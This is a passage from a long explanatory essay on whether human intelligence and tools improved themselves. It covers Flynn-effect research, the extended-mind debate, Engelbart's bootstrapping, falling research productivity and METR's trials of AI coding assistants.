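The rise is also much too fast for genetic change. If genes account for half of the variation in scores and the average rises by nine points in a 30-year generation, natural selection could produce the rise only if parents scored 18 points above the average of their own generation. That would happen if only the top 28% had children, which is nothing like what took place.

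### What an extra year of school does

People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but that is partly because high scorers tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies with one of three designs that reduce this problem.

| Who is compared | Gain per extra year | Main weakness |
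|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling who had similar scores earlier in life | 1.2 points | The earlier test measures ability imperfectly |
| People who went to school before and after a change in the law | 2.1 points | The law mostly affects those who would have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points | Nobody has tested whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

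The best-known reform took place in Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities made the change in different years, so Brinch and Galloway's *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* compares places that had just changed with places that hadn't yet. It uses the scores of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, who took the army's test at about 19. The reform raised the average score by 0.60 points and the average time at school by 0.163 years, as most boys would have stayed on anyway. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.7 points per extra year. When Brinch and Galloway pretended that the reform had happened two years earlier or later, they found no reliable effect.

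The reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum. If this helped boys who would have stayed at school anyway, 3.7 is too high, because the division assumes that the reform worked only by keeping boys at school longer. Brinch and Galloway also attribute over a third of the Flynn effect in these years, 0.6 of 1.6 points, to the reform. This is slightly too high, because about a quarter of the men lived in municipalities that adopted the reform before or after the period. The reform's share was still large, but probably under 30%.

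The smallest estimate in the table may be too large. If the first test misses some of the difference in ability between two people, the abler one is likely to get both more education and a higher score later, and the estimate will wrongly attribute some of the later gap to education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* found that the apparent effect of higher education shrinks when the analysis accounts for this.

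The gains extended beyond what schools teach. In the studies of starting dates, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge may improve people's strategies, and that school makes heavier demands on memory and reasoning than most jobs. The effect of the reforms was also about as large at age 71 as at 18. However, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no rigorous study of whether the gains add up over many years, so we can't assume that ten years of school have ten times the effect of one.

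### Food, families and practice at tests

Better nutrition and less childhood disease are also plausible causes. They would help the worst-off children most, and their effects would level off once nearly everyone was healthy and well fed. Danish conscripts' gains between the 1950s and the 1980s were largest among low scorers, which fits the first prediction. But *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of such data, reports a different explanation, that Danish schools concentrated on weaker pupils. The larger gains among low scorers are consistent with either explanation.

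Families also became smaller. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites research by Sundet and colleagues in which the decline of large families explained part of the rise in Norway. Familiarity with tests must have helped too, because a person who has seen grid puzzles before knows what kind of rule to look for. But it probably doesn't explain most of a rise that lasted for generations, since the benefit of knowing the format should soon run out.

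None of these causes excludes the others. The evidence for schooling is better mainly because governments changed schooling on particular dates, whereas diets and family sizes changed gradually, alongside much else. *Executive function Flynn effects* (2026) found that gains in mental control and related skills among older Europeans shrank substantially after the researchers accounted for age and education. That agrees with the reform studies, though it can't prove that education caused the gains.

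### Scientific spectacles

Flynn argued that modern people had put on "scientific spectacles", by which he meant the habits of classifying things, using logic on abstractions and taking hypothetical questions seriously. He didn't think people in 1900 were stupid. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Someone who gives the older answer knows about dogs and rabbits but treats their usefulness as more important than their category, much as Luria's villagers did with household objects.

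On this account, scores should have risen most on tests that reward the new habits. The gains do vary by test. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed the scores of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three versions of the same children's test between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points per decade. Scores on a test of quickly matching symbols to a code rose by about five points per decade, while vocabulary scores showed no reliable change.

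Psychologists often summarise test results with g, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. If only g had risen, each subtest would have improved in proportion to how closely it tracks g. Eight of the 11 subtests departed from that pattern. Some researchers call such gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label, pointing out that the damage from iodine deficiency doesn't follow g closely either, and nobody calls that damage unimportant. They are right that a gain can be real without being general, but their single-factor model fitted the data poorly, so it is only a rough guide to how much of the gain was general.

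### When the same score means different things

To compare generations, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each question right, regardless of their generation.

Test scores can fall even when ability does not, because questions can become harder over time. Suppose two young men take a 20-word vocabulary test that the army first used in 1954, one that year and the other in 2010. Each knows 80% of the words that people around him use. In 1954 all 20 words are in common use, so the first man gets 16 right. By 2010 five of the words are old-fashioned. The second man knows 12 of the other 15 but only one of the old-fashioned ones, so he gets 13, although he is just as good at learning words. A question can also become easier, for instance if schools start to teach the kind of rule it depends on.

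The Norwegian army's test has this weakness. It has used the same questions since 1954, in three parts: grid puzzles, word similarities and arithmetic. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that scores rose until 1993 mostly because of the grid puzzles, and later fell mostly because of the word and arithmetic parts. They attribute neither the rise nor the fall to a change in general ability.

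*Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* compared people of the same age, born at different times, on tests that asked them to continue a series of letters or words. In a series such as A, B, D, G, the letters themselves don't matter, and the solver has to notice that the gaps grow by one each time. Among people with equal total scores, those born later were better at the more abstract kind of matching. Invariance therefore failed, because equal scores did not reflect equal skills, and this makes a rise in intelligence harder to measure. But Flynn's explanation would predict this difference in skills, which makes it likely that people did get better at one kind of abstract reasoning.

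### Norwegian brothers and the reversal

Average scores have stopped rising in several countries and fallen in some. According to the magazine Reason, the average for Norwegian conscripts rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children, and that better schools and food had hidden the effect on scores for decades.

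Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers to test whether average scores fell because lower-scoring families were having more children. That could lower the national average, but it would give younger brothers no reason to do worse relative to their older brothers than before. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so the average genetic difference between older and younger brothers doesn't change from one decade to the next.

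*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), two economists' plain-language account of their own study, reports that their first comparison found a smaller decline within families than across the country. They then adjusted for three complications: brothers of unusually high or low scorers tend to score closer to the average, the disadvantage of being born later can change over time, and more men with low-scoring brothers were missing from the later data. After these adjustments, the rise and fall within families matched the national trend. The match depends on the adjustments, but even the first comparison found both a rise and a fall among brothers, so genes are a poor explanation for either. The comparison doesn't identify which part of the environment changed. Candidates for the decline include calculators and the outdated vocabulary in the army's test.

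Reports of falling scores need the same scrutiny as reports of rising ones. In 2015 researchers reported that French scores fell between 1999 and 2009, but a reanalysis that accounted for changes in how the questions worked found no evidence of a general decline.

German results are harder to dismiss. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that 15-year-olds' scores on a 16-question test of shape sequences fell by about five points per decade. The students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers later, but the researchers used a statistical model to separate real changes from changes in the questions' difficulty. Unlike the Norwegian decline, this one was in abstract puzzles, where earlier generations had gained most. But the test has no consequences for students, so part of the fall could reflect less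 effort.

In the United States, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the scores of 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 versions of a standard adult intelligence test. Scores were still rising, but by only 1.2 points per decade. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* describes a study that found an overall decline over 13 years, steepest among people aged 18 to 22 and those with less education.

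The broadest recent summary is *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, which covers more than two million people tested between 1909 and 2025. Annual score changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. The paper warns that limited measurement invariance makes many of these trends hard to interpret.

### Did the people who make discoveries gain too?

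The effect of a higher average on the small group who produce most new science and technology depends on who gains. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gains 15 points, the share of people above 130 on the old scale rises sevenfold, from 2.3% to about 16%. If only people below the average gain, the share above 130 doesn't change.

The evidence on high scorers is contradictory. In Denmark the gains were mostly among low scorers. But Winter and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which scores on grid puzzles rose by 3.5 points per decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. Another analysis, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019), suggests that large losses in formal reasoning, the most abstract kind, may accompany gains at the more concrete level below it. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson found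 in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* that Norway's grid puzzles measure high scorers poorly, so the country's long record can't resolve the contradiction.

Higher test scores might not make people more inventive. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the points people gain from education improve their work or health. Counting discoveries is also a poor way to measure inventiveness, because later researchers have had to put more effort into each one.

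Schooling could have made populations better at discovery without raising anyone's peak ability. A talented farm child who left school at 12 in 1900 had little chance of learning calculus, and a similar child in 1980 had a much better one. In Henrich's model, ten times as many learners add 2.3β to the change in skill per generation, even if no individual learns better than before. More people could also follow an abstract argument well enough to use a new technique, teach it or find a mistake in it. Mass schooling probably helped discovery mainly by bringing more people into it, and there is little good evidence that schooling made the best reasoners better.

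## Are tools and teams part of the mind that improved?

People do much of the reasoning they learn at school, such as long multiplication, partly on paper. Whether the pencil and paper are part of their thinking or only help with it affects how we describe the last five thousand years. If notation is part of the mind, people who invented better notation changed the minds that do the inventing; otherwise, they gave the same minds better instruments.

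### A Tetris button and a notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the best-known argument for counting tools as part of the mind. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turned through 90 degrees, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 300 (200 to choose the button and 100 for the turn). David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit at all.

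Now imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking, and that the button differs from it only in being outside her skull. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. This is the parity principle.
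2. Turning a shape on the screen to see whether it fits does such a job.
3. Therefore, turning the shape on the screen is part of the player's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street too. They argue that something counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, and the notebook plays that role for Otto. So he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if his brain were no different.

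Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without checking it, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information at some earlier time. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people.

One objection to counting tools as part of the mind is that a person's real mental abilities go everywhere with her, while she can leave a notebook on the bus. Clark and Chalmers reply that a tool only has to be reliably available when she needs it. People also lose the use of their memories when they are asleep or drunk.

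### How a navy ship finds its position

Otto's notebook serves one man, but the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied whole teams, the navigation crews of US Navy ships. His *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the team and its instruments as one thinking system, an approach called distributed cognition. When a ship was close to land, about five people worked together to mark its position on the chart every few minutes. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* describes how the information travelled.

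| Person | Equipment | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing takers | Telescopic sight with a scale of degrees | Aim at a landmark, read its direction and report the number by telephone |
| Recorder | Logbook | Write down the numbers |
| Plotter | Chart and plotting tools | Draw a line for each number and mark where the lines cross |

Suppose one bearing taker sights a lighthouse at 000 degrees, due north, and another sights a water tower at 090, due east. On the chart, the plotter draws a line due south from the lighthouse and another due west from the tower. The ship is where the lines cross. The bearing taker who read "090" doesn't have to think about where east is, and the plotter doesn't have to see the tower. Each step is trivial for the person who does it, as Hutchins says, but in the right order the steps compute the ship's position.

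Two bearing lines are enough to fix a ship's position, but Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that navigators always use three. The lines normally form a small triangle, which grows if one of the bearings is wrong. If the landmark is 4,000 yards away, a one-degree error shifts the line by about 70 yards at the ship, and a ten-degree error shifts it by about 700.

A sceptic could say that the plotter computes the position and the others only supply numbers. One navigator also does the job alone for most of a voyage, and the team takes over only when fixes are needed too often for one person to keep up. On this evidence, no member does the whole job while the team is working, but at least one could do it alone at a slower pace.

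How teams handle mistakes is better evidence that they have abilities of their own. Seifert and Hutchins saw a surprising number of errors, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. One reason, which nobody seems to have planned, is that sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as reading bearings, and move up to plotting, so the people who receive the numbers have produced such numbers themselves and know how they go wrong.

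In another case, an important piece of navigational equipment broke down as a ship was entering harbour. The team tried several arrangements in some confusion before settling into a new division of labour that worked. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that the organisation found this solution before any of its members did, because each of them was only adjusting to the work in front of him. Similarly, French students improved wheels without coming to understand them better.

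The equipment also stores the work of people long dead. Hutchins, in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, gives the example of the three-minute rule for finding a ship's speed. A navigator measures how many yards the ship travels in three minutes and drops the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile, though the exact speed in this case is about 14.8 knots. Nearly all navigators can use the rule, but few know why it works.

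### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a fallacy, using a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. They argue that a notebook can likewise affect Otto's thinking all day without being part of it.

They say that deciding what belongs to the mind requires an account of what makes a process mental. Their account requires representations whose meaning doesn't come from a social convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean something because English speakers agree on how to use them, but nobody had to agree on what the states of Inga's brain mean.

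Clark replies that people also think with mental images of conventional symbols, such as overlapping circles that stand for sets. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention explains how the circles on paper got their meaning, but the mental image may get its meaning in another way. Nobody could picture a car before there were cars, but it doesn't follow that a mental picture of a car depends on an agreement about what it shows. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their test is open to dispute.

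The charge of fallacy is fair against anyone who infers "it is part of his mind" directly from "he always uses it". But Clark and Chalmers also claim that the notebook does the same job as Inga's memory. Adams and Aizawa have a better objection to this claim. They argue that human memory follows psychological laws of learning and recall, and that there is no good evidence that a person with a notebook follows the same laws. Clark thinks a more general science of storing and retrieving information might cover both. It might, but he would have to show that such a science explains something.

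Some defenders of the extended mind rely less on the sameness of tools and brains. *From computers to cultivation*, a paper on evolutionary psychology, distinguishes the parity principle from a "complementarity principle", on which outside resources matter because they add to what brains do. Complementarity suits numerals much better, since written digits are useful because they don't fade as memories do. But its defenders can't use the argument from parity, and a critic can reply that a tool that complements the mind sounds separate from it.

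In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert defends a more cautious position, which he calls embedded cognition. He accepts that thinking may depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on things outside the body, but holds that the thinking stays in the organism. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other living thing in the room. You can find her by looking for signs of life, without comparing everything you see with a detailed mental picture of her. The room makes the task easier, but there is no need to call it part of your mind. Even if we can't understand the thinking without the room, that doesn't make the room part of the thinking. Historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion.

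Rupert argues that the extended view at best reinterprets results that the embedded view already explains, so psychologists should keep the theory that requires less change. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, arguing that it takes "one step too many" to explain everything Otto does by his beliefs about what the notebook says instead of his beliefs about the world. Each view is simpler in one respect, and it is hard to see what experiment would decide between them. Wheeler, another philosopher, illustrates the remaining disagreement with a jigsaw puzzle. Both sides agree that moving the pieces helps a person solve it, but they disagree about whether the pieces, like her neurons, are physically part of her thinking.

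### Tools that belong to everybody

Otto's notebook is a strange model for cumulative culture because it is useful only to Otto, whereas numerals, sea charts and the three-minute rule have thousands of users and remain in use after those people die. Sterelny (2010), in *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?*, therefore prefers to treat tools as scaffolding, meaning support for thinking that people build into their surroundings. He thinks the extended mind accurately describes only the extreme cases. The wider process is niche construction, one of Mesoudi and Thornton's extended criteria for cumulative culture.

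Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, reports Sterelny's claim that each generation provides the most important of these resources collectively to the next. Greenwood thinks this leaves out the more basic resources that matter most, which are those that build brains. In emotional development, Greenwood argues, a child gets these from one person at a time, in exchanges that affect both of them. That correction is fair for infancy, but a child can't learn positional numerals from a parent unless other people invented them first.

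Sharing also makes trust harder. In *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, Parsell (2005) discusses Sterelny's challenge to the condition that people accept outside information more or less automatically. Other people have access to a public source, and some may want to mislead its users, so sensible users should check it, which takes effort. The navigators draw a third line as a check because they don't automatically trust the other two. One of the best examples of people and tools thinking together therefore fits Clark and Chalmers's conditions rather badly.

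Hutchins and Clark disagree about this wider system as well. According to *Socially distributed cognitive agency* (Kiverstein and Newsome, 2012), Clark holds that an extended mind always has a biological organism at its centre, while Hutchins sees shared cultural practices as an important source of its organisation. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013), Hutchins therefore proposes that researchers shift their attention from local examples of extended minds to the whole cultural system around them. This focus is more useful for the history of numerals, whether or not such a system counts as a mind, since Al-Samaw'al and Stevin could build on earlier notation only because it was public.

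### What happens without the aid?

"Cognitive offloading" is psychologists' term for using something outside the head in place of memory or calculation. Clark and Chalmers point out that a person who loses a tool performs worse, just as she would if she lost part of her brain. This isn't evidence for their view over Rupert's, because someone who merely depends on a tool will also do worse without it.

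How much worse a person performs without a tool depends on what she learned while using it. Abacus experts can calculate without the abacus, but people who have long relied on a calculator may not be able to calculate without one. The ship's team coped badly when it first lost its equipment, then reorganised the work. A test that allows the tool won't show which of these would happen if it were taken away.

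Offloading can also make memory easier to manipulate. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada in which volunteers had to memorise a list of words and could type them out to help. When the researchers slipped an extra word into the typed lists, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there from the start. Clark and Chalmers had left open whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had put in his notebook, but these volunteers apparently did believe the added word.

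According to New Scientist, Clark regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, but he worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI and other online services will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack takes those services away. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. He also says outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the person's brain knows.

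Others are more cautious about AI. Nyholm (2023) weighs both the hope that AI might enhance people's minds by extending them and the worry that people will get less practice at using their own intelligence. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI risks reducing students' own mental activity by doing the work for them. These are philosophical arguments, and they can't show how much skill people lose.

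### Do the two views predict different growth?

Suppose an astronomer needs ten hours to work out the orbit of a comet: eight for arithmetic and two for deciding what to calculate and interpreting the result. If tables of logarithms make the arithmetic ten times faster, the job takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 hours, so she can do about 3.6 times as much work in the same time. On Clark and Chalmers's view, her mind may have become 3.6 times as fast at this job, provided that she uses the tables as Otto uses his notebook. Rupert could accept the same figures but would say that she has the same mind with a better instrument.

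They also agree if the improvement feeds back on itself. Suppose every 10% gain in speed helps her and her colleagues make better tables, which add a further 2%. The reinvestment factor is 0.2 and the total gain is the same whether the tables are inside or outside her mind.

Each description makes one mistake more tempting. Someone who counts only the brain as the improver may conclude that there was no feedback, because brains stayed the same, although algebraic notation plainly helped people invent decimals. Someone who includes the tools may forget that part of the system didn't improve. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the astronomer would still need two hours for the rest, so she could never work more than five times as fast as before. Forecasting growth requires knowing which steps got faster and how much of the work the slow steps still make up, and neither depends on where the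 mind ends.

The choice does determine who or what improved itself. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the "intellectual explosion" in recent human evolution may be due as much to language, which let people spread their thinking into the world, as to any separate change in the brain. Rupert could accept that history and still say language was a tool people used, not part of their minds. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and her tools as a single system to improve, and the AI researcher François Chollet goes further and calls civilisation as a whole the intelligence that improves itself. On both views, a better notation is by definition an improvement to the system that is improving itself.

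## Did computers make people better at improving their tools?

Simon Stevin's decimals helped later mathematicians, but he published them to make sums easier for merchants and surveyors. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed computer tools partly so that the people who built them could build better ones. His project was probably the closest anyone had come to deliberately making people better at improving their tools, but it did not succeed in the way he hoped.

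### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated the person as one part of a system that also included language (with its concepts and notation), artifacts (physical tools), methodology (the procedures people follow) and training in how to use these.

A change to one part of this system can spread to the others. Engelbart imagined a writing machine, in effect a word processor, that would let a writer cut up old drafts and rearrange the pieces. Because new drafts would take less retyping, the writer could try out more versions of an argument, and an office could adopt working methods that had been too laborious before.

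To show how much depends on the tool, Engelbart also made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, he had to write larger if he wanted to hurry, and his arm soon got tired. He thought a civilisation whose best writing tool was this clumsy would have kept different records and organised its government and trade differently. People would also have experimented less with complicated ideas, he thought, because working them out on paper would have taken so much effort.

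The brick experiment showed only that people write more slowly with an unwieldy pencil. The claim about civilisation is a thought experiment, though the history of decimals suggests that easier notation can lead to new ideas as well as faster arithmetic.

Engelbart recommended that the research start with computer programmers, because they could use better programming tools to write the next set of tools. He later called this strategy bootstrapping. His team would do its daily work with the system it was building, notice what got in the way, fix it, and use the improved version to make the next improvement.

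On 9 December 1968 he demonstrated the results to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. He used a mouse, which the public had never seen before, to edit text on a screen and jump between linked documents. He also worked on a shared screen with colleagues 30 miles away, whom the audience could see by video. According to *Historic Firsts*, a page from the institute that continues his work, he first imagined people working at computer screens in 1951, when hardly anyone had seen a computer.

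But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Several members went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which refined the mouse and built it into a kind of computer that was easier to use. *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, also from his institute, argues that researchers and the market took a very different path and fell far short of what he had shown to be possible.

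### Why didn't the tools take off?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this case in 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. One tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and tools can aid each other in a loop. For example, a programmer might use a text editor to write a better compiler, then use the compiler to build a faster editor. UberTool plans to secretly improve its tools through such a loop until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

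Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone to UberTool's method, though Engelbart had no plans to take over the world. Engelbart understood early that computers were unusually good at helping people improve computers, knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and had a skilled team working on them for years. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

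Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. His explanation is close to Henrich's idea of a collective brain.

Yudkowsky put more weight on the part of thinking that computers left unchanged. They helped with the visible part, such as typing and moving symbols around, but most of the work of finding a good idea or sentence happens in the brain, where people can't observe it. Suppose Engelbart expected cut-and-paste to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their mental work went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%. Only gains that help people build better tools can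 produce further gains, so the reinvestment factor, k, would be far below 1.

He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. Engelbart's group could improve its software, but it depended on other companies for its hardware and electricity. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, working 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

Yudkowsky had suggested, as one possible reply to Hanson, that a computer gives people roughly a 10% advantage. Hanson asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky answered that he had meant 10% as a generous estimate of how much smarter computers made people. He said that computers obviously help far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals,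 but that office work doesn't lead to better tools. He doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

That explanation covers office work, but it doesn't address the harder half of Hanson's question, which was about computer tools in general, not just the mouse. Engineers could still draw a chip's layout by hand in the early 1970s, but nobody could design a chip with billions of transistors that way. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point the next day, when he wrote that some of the ways people use computers to improve computers come close to being a repeatable cycle. But he still thought computers had improved human thinking less than the Scientific Revolution had.

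His argument about hidden work is plausible, but the factor of ten is only an illustration, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. He also complicated the argument with a story about an older science-fiction writer who had gone back to the typewriter because the word processor made it too easy to keep revising, and writing had stopped being fun. So cut-and-paste can change how people write as well as how fast, as Engelbart predicted, but for this writer the change was for the worse.

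One failed project isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. A team that loses its funding stops improving its tools whatever its k is, and nobody measured how much faster each version let the team build the next. Engelbart's ideas did better elsewhere. As Yudkowsky put it, computer mice did take over the world, but gradually, as part of ordinary economic growth.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

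The computer industry is a better place to look for a feedback loop than Engelbart's team, because it has far more people and its engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use earlier ones. For decades the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pace known as Moore's law.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the chip industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of its chips. They define research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, so if 100 researchers achieve that, each contributes 0.41 percentage points. If the same growth later takes 1,800 researchers, each contributes only 0.023 points, and research productivity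 has fallen by a factor of 18. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline in research productivity as about 6.8%.

Bloom and colleagues compared research effort across the US economy with the growth of productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Since the 1930s research effort had grown 23-fold while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41. EdCentral quotes their conclusion that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund used the same method and found similar declines in China and Germany.

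Research productivity depends on both how good the tools are and how hard the remaining problems are, so computers may have helped researchers a lot even though productivity fell. If the next improvement became 18 times harder to find and the tools made no difference, researchers would need 18 times the effort. They would need the same effort if the problems became 90 times harder and better tools made each researcher five times as effective. The figures for Moore's law fit both cases equally well. They do show that, on this measure, better tools did not keep up with harder problems, so the industry had to keep spending more.

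One of several objections to the measure is that it counts percentage growth. The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, agrees that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure, but asks why it should be the benchmark. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 adds 2,000, while going from one billion to two billion adds a billion. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each researcher adds nearly 28,000 times as many transistors as before. Percentage growth is still a sensible choice for an economist, since living standards also compound, but there are other ways to count ideas.

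Counting the researchers is just as difficult. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a company that buys more computers for its laboratory appears to have hired more people. They also have to decide which companies' spending counts towards Moore's law. An early draft put the increase in researchers at 75-fold, not 18-fold, according to the abstract quoted in Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017). Over the same period, that would mean research productivity fell by about 10% a year. Both versions show a steep fall, but the estimated increase changed by a factor of four between drafts, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the fall.

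The economy-wide figure has another weakness, because productivity can slow for reasons unrelated to research, such as regulation or a shift of workers into services.

### Do programmers know how much AI helps them?

Trials can keep the difficulty of the problems roughly constant by comparing people who have a tool with people who don't. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI assistants in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

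METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
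| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The intervals in the last two rows both include no effect. But the later trial probably underestimates how much AI helped, because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but call their data very weak evidence of how much.

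The average may also hide large differences. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and the programmers, compared with about 6% overall.

Self-reports are easier to collect and show much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needed one. As in Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart, a large gain in one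 part of the work may add little to the result.

Even the lower figures may well be too high. Programmers in the first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew this, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

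Because programmers are reluctant to work without AI, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an AI model further training, and were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't avoid tasks that suited AI particularly well or badly. But this was a pilot with a single task whose success is easy to measure, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

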